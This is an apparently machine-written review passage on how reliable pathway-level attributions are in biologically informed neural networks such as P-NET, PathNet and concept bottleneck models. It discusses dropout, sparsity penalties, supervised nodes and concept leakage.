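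*How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction* (2026) examines which brain networks a model relies on when it predicts a person's cognitive performance from brain scans. The results for one person were far less reproducible across visits than estimates from a single session suggested, and most of their apparent stability came from a pattern common to the whole cohort. The paper recommends reporting how well results agree between visits and comparing them with a permutation test. For P-NET, the equivalent of a second visit is a second group of patients with the same cancer.

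Such a group already exists for prostate cancer, since both MSK-IMPACT and P-NET's original data include patients with the disease. A researcher could restrict the original data to the genes in MSK-IMPACT, train networks on each dataset, and check whether the differential scores agree more between the two prostate cohorts than between prostate and lung. They would first have to remove any patients who appear in both datasets.

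### How much data P-NET needs

In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues, including four of P-NET's original developers, tested how much data P-NET needs to detect a known signal. They simulated 100 genes in two classes of samples. Some genes had different averages in the two classes, which is a linear signal. Others had the same average in both classes but were correlated with each other in only one, so a network could detect this signal only by combining genes. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.5 for random guessing when the classes are the same size and 1 for perfect prediction.

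Stronger correlations among the genes almost never improved the predictions with 1,000 samples, but with 10,000 samples and no linear signal, accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.88 as the correlations increased. P-NET's original dataset and the four from MSK-IMPACT are much closer to 1,000 samples, so the network may have missed pathways in those cohorts whose genes matter only in combination.

A strong signal in some genes could also keep P-NET from detecting a weaker signal in others. With 10,000 samples, P-NET recovered about 80% of the genes that had only a correlation signal when the data contained no linear signal, but about 60% when other genes had a strong linear signal. A gene can therefore lose importance in a new cohort because another gene has become a better predictor, even if the first gene's role hasn't changed.

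For a second simulation, Miller and colleagues took the real mutations of 943 prostate cancer patients, divided the patients into two classes at random, and changed only how often *AR* was mutated in each class. P-NET ranked *AR* first whenever its predictions were better than chance. But when *AR* was mutated in only one in 1,000 patients of the first class, P-NET failed to predict the class even with a strong signal. The strongest they tried multiplied the odds of a mutation by 30, which gives about 14 mutations among the 471 patients in the second class and at most one in the first. A simple test would find this difference significant, but only 3% of the second class have the mutation, so it can't improve the predictions much.

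When *AR* mutations were equally common in both classes, the gene's rank still improved as they became more frequent. Since the classes were random, this amounts to a shuffled-label control. It supports the suspicion that P-NET's shuffled-label scores depend on how often a gene is altered as well as on the wiring, which also complicates the comparison of the four cancers.

Miller and colleagues added inherited variants to the tumour mutations of the same 943 patients. Accuracy did not improve, but *BRCA2*, a gene with a known inherited link to metastatic prostate cancer, rose from rank 388 to rank 78 among 4,854 genes. They count this as better prioritisation, and it may be. The change also shows how much a gene's importance can depend on what was measured, even when the patients and outcomes stay the same. Genes with data on inherited variants receive an extra input, which might improve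 their ranks even if the variants were uninformative. Shuffling the variants among patients would test this. With inherited variants alone, *BRCA2* ranked first, but P-NET predicted poorly, and Miller and colleagues themselves say that ranks mean little when predictions are close to chance.

Miller and colleagues found that recovery of the right genes varied less across ten random seeds when the predictions were better. But they put the signal into genes, so there was no correct answer for the pathway nodes, and they didn't measure whether those nodes were stable. They varied the number of uninformative genes but didn't test noisy measurements, so the values of the informative genes stayed exact.

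### Three pathway models on five cancers

*TRAPS* (Banik, Ghafoor and colleagues, 2026) compared three pathway models on 2,622 patients with breast, lung, prostate, thyroid, or head and neck cancer. The models were BINN, which follows the Reactome hierarchy, and two graph networks, GraphPath and PATH. Their inputs were activity scores for 1,706 pathways, calculated from gene expression before training. The models predicted whether a patient had received targeted therapy, whether they had received radiation, and whether they had survived at least six months.

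The benchmark mainly measures accuracy, and no model was best at everything. The highest AUC was 0.92, which GraphPath achieved for targeted therapy in prostate cancer. Only 54 of the 496 prostate patients had received this therapy, and GraphPath was tested on a tenth of the patients, so this AUC is probably based on about five treated men. Banik and colleagues fixed the random seed at 42 for every model and cohort, so the results don't show how much the AUCs or importance scores vary between training runs.

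They did compare the importance scores of BINN and GraphPath, and counted a pathway as "convergent" if its normalised scores differed by less than 0.50. If the scores run from 0 to 1, two random numbers in that range would meet this generous threshold 75% of the time. Both models also use Reactome's relations between pathways, so they could give high scores to the same well-connected pathways.

The two models agreed most on the pathway "ERK/MAPK Targets", which was important in several cancers and for several outcomes. Banik and colleagues see this consistency as strong support for the pathway's biological relevance, whereas Esser-Skala and Fortelny had seen similar consistency in P-NET as a symptom of wiring bias. ERK and MAPK signalling does drive many tumours, so Banik and colleagues' interpretation is plausible, but the benchmark has no shuffled-label control that could support it. The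 data also come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, so another paper that finds the same pathway in that collection has not tested it on new patients. Selby and colleagues found that the collection is one of the most popular sources for these models, and they warn that biases in how such collections sampled their patients may limit how far the results generalise.

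## Training constraints that tie a node to its concept

Data from more patients can make an importance score more reliable, but it cannot distinguish between two networks that make the same predictions for everyone. A designer can distinguish between them by changing how the network trains. In the shared-gene example, pathway A computes g1 + a·g2, pathway B computes g3 + (2 − a)·g2, and the outcome is their sum, g1 + 2·g2 + g3, which does not depend on a. A useful constraint has to set a to the value that holds in the cell, but most remedies set it without using any information about the cell.

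### Dropout in knowledge-primed networks

Fortelny and Bock designed their knowledge-primed networks as signalling cascades in reverse. Gene expression feeds into nodes for transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on and off), these feed into nodes for signalling proteins, and the output node represents a receptor on the cell surface. Their main test was to predict from gene expression which of 1,735 single cells had been stimulated through the T cell receptor.

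Ordinary training gave accurate predictions, but the importance scores had three problems. They varied between replicates when the network had redundant routes, they did not reflect how well each node predicted the outcome, and they were high for well-connected nodes regardless of the data. Fortelny and Bock addressed the third problem by training on control inputs. For the first two, they used dropout, which sets randomly chosen nodes to zero for each cell at each training step.

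To study redundancy, they simulated 2,000 cells and a small network in which two hidden nodes, A and B, both received informative genes. Over 90 replicates, the scores of A and B had a correlation of −0.79, so a network that used A heavily tended to use B little. When they dropped 30% of the hidden nodes at each training step, the correlation rose to 0.99. This correlation compares two nodes over many replicates, whereas the seed test compares two replicates over many nodes. A value near 1 means A and B gain or lose importance together, but their joint importance could still differ between replicates.

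On the T cell data, 10% dropout raised the median correlation between replicates' scores from 0.737 to 0.912, while the median AUC hardly changed, from 0.984 to 0.982. This is a substantial gain in reproducibility, although a quarter of the correlations were still below 0.814. Fortelny and Bock also had to exempt nodes with a single onward connection from dropout, because training otherwise failed in such a sparse network.

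The shared-gene example shows what dropout does to the labels. If it removes each pathway node with probability p and scales up the remaining ones by 1/(1 − p), as the usual software does, it adds this amount to the average squared error of a network that otherwise predicts perfectly:

p/(1 − p) × (average of hA² + average of hB²)

With independent genes of mean 0 and variance 1, the bracket equals 2 + a² + (2 − a)², which is smallest at a = 1. Dropout therefore pushes every replicate towards an even split of gene 2's effect, whether or not the cell splits it evenly. Dropout also leaves the signs and scales of the nodes unconstrained, because the formula depends only on their contributions.

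Dropout on the input genes addresses the second problem. Fortelny and Bock simulated three hidden nodes with several informative genes each and three with only one. Training with input dropout gave the two groups clearly different scores, which ordinary training did not. If each training step drops 30% of the inputs, a node with one informative gene loses its signal 30% of the time, while a node with five loses all of it only 0.2% of the time. The scores then favour pathways whose signal is spread over many genes. This suits pathways that change as a whole, but may rank a pathway too low if it matters because of one mutated gene.

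Fortelny and Bock checked whether high-scoring nodes in networks trained on real data included known regulators of T cell signalling, and found the strongest enrichment at 10% dropout. However, before the correction for connectivity, networks with shuffled links showed a similar enrichment, even when they had trained on control inputs that contained no real data. After the correction, the real network was among those with the strongest enrichment, so the correction mattered at least as much as the dropout for this result. The check also covered only which proteins rank high, and they did not compare any node's activation with the activity of its protein.

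### What 2,560 autoencoders showed about dropout

In a larger study that did look at activations, *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration, Pathway Activity Inference*, da Costa Avelar, Ou-Yang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on several kinds of molecular data from breast tumours. Each of 50 pathways has its own small encoder, which receives only that pathway's genes and outputs one number. The decoder reconstructs all the measurements from these 50 numbers. They applied dropout to the pathway nodes at ten rates from 0 to 90% and trained 256 networks at each rate, or 2,560 in total. At 90%, only about five pathways were active at a time.

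They measured consistency in several ways, which turned out to matter:

| Measure | What it compares between two networks |
|---|---|
| Absolute Pearson correlation | One pathway's activations over the same tumours |
| Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | The overall pattern of similarities between tumours, without matching nodes |
| Kendall's τ-b | The full ranking of pathways by their link to subtype or survival |
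| Average precision at K | The top K pathways of those rankings |

The correlation between same-named nodes rose with the dropout rate and jumped sharply between 70 and 80%. CKA was stable over most of the range and fell slightly at the same point. Predictions of tumour subtype and survival from the pathway activations worsened slowly as dropout increased, then clearly between 70 and 80%.

At high dropout, the pathways also became more like one another. da Costa Avelar and colleagues describe the pathways' signal as "bleached" and suspect that noise during training drives the network towards generic representations. A plausible reason is that the decoder has to rebuild the whole tumour profile from whichever five pathways remain, so training favours nodes that carry the strongest pattern their genes share with those of all the other nodes. If that pattern is how fast the tumour grows, all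 50 nodes will approximate growth rate in every replicate, despite their different labels.

Dropout of 80 or 90% changed which pathways ranked as informative about subtype and survival, compared with lower rates. As dropout increased, agreement between replicates seemed to decline for the subtype ranking, while for the survival ranking it stayed stable and rose at the highest rate. A researcher who looked only at the correlation of activations would have chosen 90% dropout and obtained the least specific nodes. A simple safeguard is to correlate each node with the node of the same name in another replicate and with the differently named nodes there. The label gains support only if the node with the same name matches clearly better than the others.

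### Fixing signs and scales

Sign constraints can prevent a node from being flipped. If all weights into a node must be zero or positive, its activation cannot fall as its gene values increase, although the value of a can still be anywhere between 0 and 2. The constraint can also rule out the correct weights, because many pathways contain inhibitors. If a pathway's true activity is g1 − g2, for example, the best node without negative weights uses only gene 1, and its correlation with the true activity is 0.71 if the genes vary independently. A designer can avoid this by taking the sign of each link from a database that records activation and inhibition, or by requiring a positive weight for just one gene known to rise with the process.

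Researchers can also align signs after training. Da Costa Avelar and colleagues take one replicate as the reference, flip the sign of any node in the other replicates that correlates negatively with the same node in the reference, and then average the replicates. If a node's activations for three tumours are (1, 0, −1) in the reference and (−0.8, 0, 0.8) in another replicate, the plain average is (0.1, 0, −0.1) and the aligned average is (0.9, 0, −0.9). The sign is still arbitrary because it comes from the reference network. They therefore advise readers to interpret activations as contrasts between samples and, where the biological direction is known, to use it to set the sign.

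Scales are easier to fix, for instance by dividing each node's activations by their standard deviation. Correcting a node's sign or scale doesn't help if the node tracks the wrong thing. The strigolactone node in the plant simulation would have tracked its hormone just as poorly with the right sign.

### Sparsity penalties and overlapping gene sets

Penalties on the weights differ in which solution they favour. In the shared-gene example, they work out as follows, with dropout for comparison:

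| Penalty | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 2 | Favoured a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene 2's squared weights | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Gene 2's absolute weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | Any from 0 to 2 |
| Number of links in use | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 or 2 |
| 10% dropout of pathway nodes | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 1 |

A penalty on the number of links, the strictest form of sparsity, leaves two solutions that rank the pathways in opposite orders, and the result depends on the random seed. Sparsity can therefore make replicates disagree more, whereas dropout makes them agree on an even split between the pathways. If gene 2 really acts through a single pathway, one of the sparse solutions is correct and the even split is wrong. A researcher who trains many replicates with a sparsity penalty would see two groups of scores for each pathway, an ambiguity that 50 identical even splits would not reveal.

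Changing the gene sets removes the ambiguity. Merging pathways A and B into one node forces it to compute g1 + 2·g2 + g3, apart from sign and scale, but makes the label vaguer. Assigning gene 2 to only one of the pathways keeps both labels and also determines what each node contributes. However, this assumes which pathway gene 2 belongs to, and training data cannot show whether that assumption is wrong.

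*Protein-protein interaction priors shape biologically coherent latent spaces*, a preprint, uses a softer constraint. It adds a term to the training penalty that encourages each hidden unit of an autoencoder to use genes whose proteins interact, and discourages different units from using the same genes. On DNA methylation data, the units learned compact groups of genes with little overlap, without a loss of reconstruction accuracy. The groups corresponded to processes such as cell cycle control and immune signalling. This correspondence is partly built in, because the penalty favours genes whose proteins interact, and proteins in the same process tend to interact. The result is stronger evidence that a unit has the right genes than that its activation tracks the process.

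### Small functions in place of single weights

Another idea is to replace the weights with equations for the reactions. A common equation for the speed of an enzyme reaction is Vmax·S/(K + S), where S is the concentration of the starting material, Vmax is the top speed and K is the value of S at which the reaction runs at half that speed. Biochemists can measure K in a test tube, and a network that used such measurements would have much less freedom than one with arbitrary weights.

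*Knowledge-driven interpretable neural networks provide mechanistic insight* (2026) goes part of the way. It presents PathNet, in which every node is a measured molecule and every link has its own small function. If molecule i has a link to molecule j, the network updates the value of j to

vj + w2·σ(w1·vi + b1) + b2

Here vi and vj are the measured values, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and training sets the other four numbers. The abstract describes this as modelling reactions "analytically", but the four numbers are not physical constants. The network ignores the reaction directions given in the database and passes signals towards a few molecules the user selects. The paper warns that a fitted function may run opposite to the biological direction, and treats the functions as predictive associations.

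Starting each node from its own measurement is an advantage over P-NET, whose pathway nodes begin with no value. But the added terms can outweigh the measurement, and the function from i to j is not trained to predict the measured value of j. The function is also not unique, because when several links feed one molecule, only the sum of their b2 values matters. Different weights can also produce the same function. If σ is ReLU and the offsets are zero, w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 0.4 give the same curve as w1 = 4 and w2 = 0.05. PathNet keeps a link for interpretation only if both weights exceed a threshold in absolute value, so a threshold of 0.1 would keep the first version of this link and delete the second.

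The paper includes a simulation in which the informative molecules lie three links away from the selected ones. PathNet had an average AUC of 0.976 with the correct links and 0.979 when the inner links were partly randomised. The average fell to 0.494 with a wrong graph that had no short route from the informative molecules to the selected ones. The paper rightly concludes that a model can stay accurate with wrong wiring, so accuracy does not show that individual links are correct.

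However, the simulation cannot test the learned functions. The molecules between the informative ones and the selected ones contained only noise, so there was no true relationship to recover along those links. PathNet still passed the signal through them and predicted almost perfectly. On real data, its accuracy was 0.952 for the oestrogen receptor status of breast tumours and 0.725 for admission to intensive care with COVID-19. In both cases, the support for its links comes from the literature, and the paper recommends further experiments.

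### Training a node on a measurement

A second outcome can settle a where P-NET's intermediate predictions of a single outcome cannot, and the PathNet paper likewise suggests that graded or multiple outcomes could preserve signals that one coarse outcome misses. The most direct remedy gives a node its own target, namely a measurement of the process it is named after. Selby and colleagues distinguish methods that build knowledge into a network's connections from methods that put it into the training penalty. This one does both:

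L = L_outcome + λ·Σ(h_v − m_v)²

L_outcome is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, h_v is the activation of node v for a patient, and m_v is the measured level of the process in that patient's sample. The sum covers all nodes with a measurement, and λ sets the weight given to matching h_v to m_v. Renaming a node would now change the training, because the node would be matched to a different measurement.

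In the shared-gene example, suppose the laboratory finds that the activity of pathway A equals g1. The second term is then λ·a² on average, which is zero only at a = 0, so node A must compute g1 with the correct sign and scale. To fit the outcome, node B must then contribute g3 + 2·g2, so measuring pathway A also determines the contribution of node B. Random measurement errors do little harm if there are enough patients, because they average out.

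Systematic errors do not average out. If the laboratory test also responds to gene 2 and returns g1 + 0.5·g2, training will settle on a = 0.5 and the node will reproduce the error. Measurements of biological processes are nearly always proxies of this kind. RNA is the cheapest to measure, but Fortelny and Bock found that the signalling proteins and transcription factors their network ranked highly rarely differed in RNA between stimulated and unstimulated cells. Training those nodes to match RNA levels would have made them represent the wrong quantity. The phosphate groups on the proteins, which often control the proteins' activity, would be a better target, and Fortelny and Bock propose comparing their results with phosphorylation data.

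Most pathways have no established measurement, and few patient cohorts include the measurements that do exist. A pathway score calculated from gene expression cannot replace a measurement if the network also receives gene expression, because the node would only learn to reproduce the score's formula. To test the match, researchers need new samples and a comparison with a network trained without the measurement. Some hidden nodes, such as the sucrose node in the plant simulation, matched their quantities without being trained to, so the constraint may contribute little to a good match.

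### Concept leakage

Computer scientists have studied supervised nodes for years in concept bottleneck models. Such a model predicts concepts that people understand, such as "black wings", and then uses them to predict a label, such as the species of a bird. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes three ways to train one. Joint training minimises a weighted sum of the two penalties, like the formula above. Sequential training fits the concept predictor before the label predictor. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts and receives the predicted ones only when the model is in use.

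The main difficulty is leakage, where a concept node carries information beyond its concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls it "the most fundamental drawback" of supervised concept learning. For example, a node might be meant to output 1 when a cell cycle checkpoint is active and 0 when it is not, in a cohort where checkpoints are unrelated to metastasis. When the checkpoint is active, the node outputs 0.9 for metastatic tumours and 0.8 for others. When the checkpoint is inactive, it outputs 0.2 for metastatic tumours and 0.1 for others. Rounding the output gives the correct checkpoint status for every patient, but later layers can still use the first decimal place to determine whether the tumour is metastatic.

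Researchers distinguish two kinds of leakage. A node has task leakage if it carries more information about the outcome than the true concept does. It has inter-concept leakage if it carries more information about another concept than the true concept does. For example, a "DNA repair" node would have inter-concept leakage if it encoded more about the cell cycle than true DNA repair activity does.

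Even an almost perfect match with a measurement does not exclude leakage. Let pathway A contain genes 1 and 2, let pathway B contain only gene 1, and let both measured activities equal g1. The outcome is g1 + 2·g2, so neither process explains gene 2's effect. A network can still predict it exactly:

hA = g1 + 0.01·g2

hB = g1

y = 200·hA − 199·hB

If the genes vary independently with equal variance, node A has a correlation of 0.99995 with its measurement. For a patient with g1 = 1 and g2 = 3, the two nodes contribute 206 and −199, which sum to the correct 7. These importance scores are absurd, and a penalty on large weights would discourage them but would still allow smaller leaks. Replacing node A's activation of 1.03 with the measured value of 1 changes the prediction from 7 to 1. This kind of replacement is a good test for leakage, because using a concept's correct value should not ruin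 a prediction that depends on the concept itself.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by comparing the model's accuracy with that of the best possible predictor that uses only the true concepts. If that predictor is right 85% of the time and the model is right 90% of the time, the extra 5 points must come from information other than the true concepts. A model that scores below 85% may still leak, so this measure cannot rule leakage out.

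*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares the information directly in four kinds of model, each trained once. Task leakage was 0.052 in the standard concept bottleneck model, 0.098 in one that represents each concept by a list of numbers, and 0.108 in a probabilistic one. It was 0.002 in an energy-based model, but that model predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so low leakage doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. The higher leakage in the model with a list of numbers per concept is also a concern for DCell, whose many neurons per subsystem leave plenty of room for extra information.

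*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that round each concept to yes or no before predicting the label, which would remove the difference between the checkpoint node's values of 0.9 and 0.8. Rounding suits a mutation better than a process that varies by degrees, such as the speed of cell division. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges concepts in a decision tree, so that each prediction depends only on the concepts along one path. The paper argues mathematically that a flat layer with enough random concepts can preserve the information needed to separate the classes, whereas a tree needs many more. The result for flat layers is consistent with the finding that random pathways predict as well as real ones. The tree's protection against random concepts probably does not extend to P-NET or DCell, which also have layers but combine all their nodes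 in every prediction.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when a user corrects its concepts. Concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list predicts poorly. In an experiment with bird photographs, models that limit task leakage lost more accuracy than other models when trained on fewer concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training models to predict well when all concepts are set to their true values.

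This position is reasonable for a diagnostic tool, but not for a biologist who reads the nodes as findings. A "DNA repair" node that also carries other information misrepresents DNA repair, even if it improves the diagnosis. Concepts are also usually incomplete in biology, where thousands of processes influence the disease but only a handful have been measured, so training will strongly favor leakage.

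An unlabelled node can relieve that pressure. In the example with the weights of 200 and −199, an extra node connected to gene 2 could contribute 2·g2, and node A could then match its measurement exactly. Some concept bottleneck models include unlabelled nodes for this reason. However, these nodes may come to account for most of the prediction. The labelled nodes may then track their processes accurately, but the network hardly uses them, so their importance scores are weak evidence of whether those processes matter for the disease.
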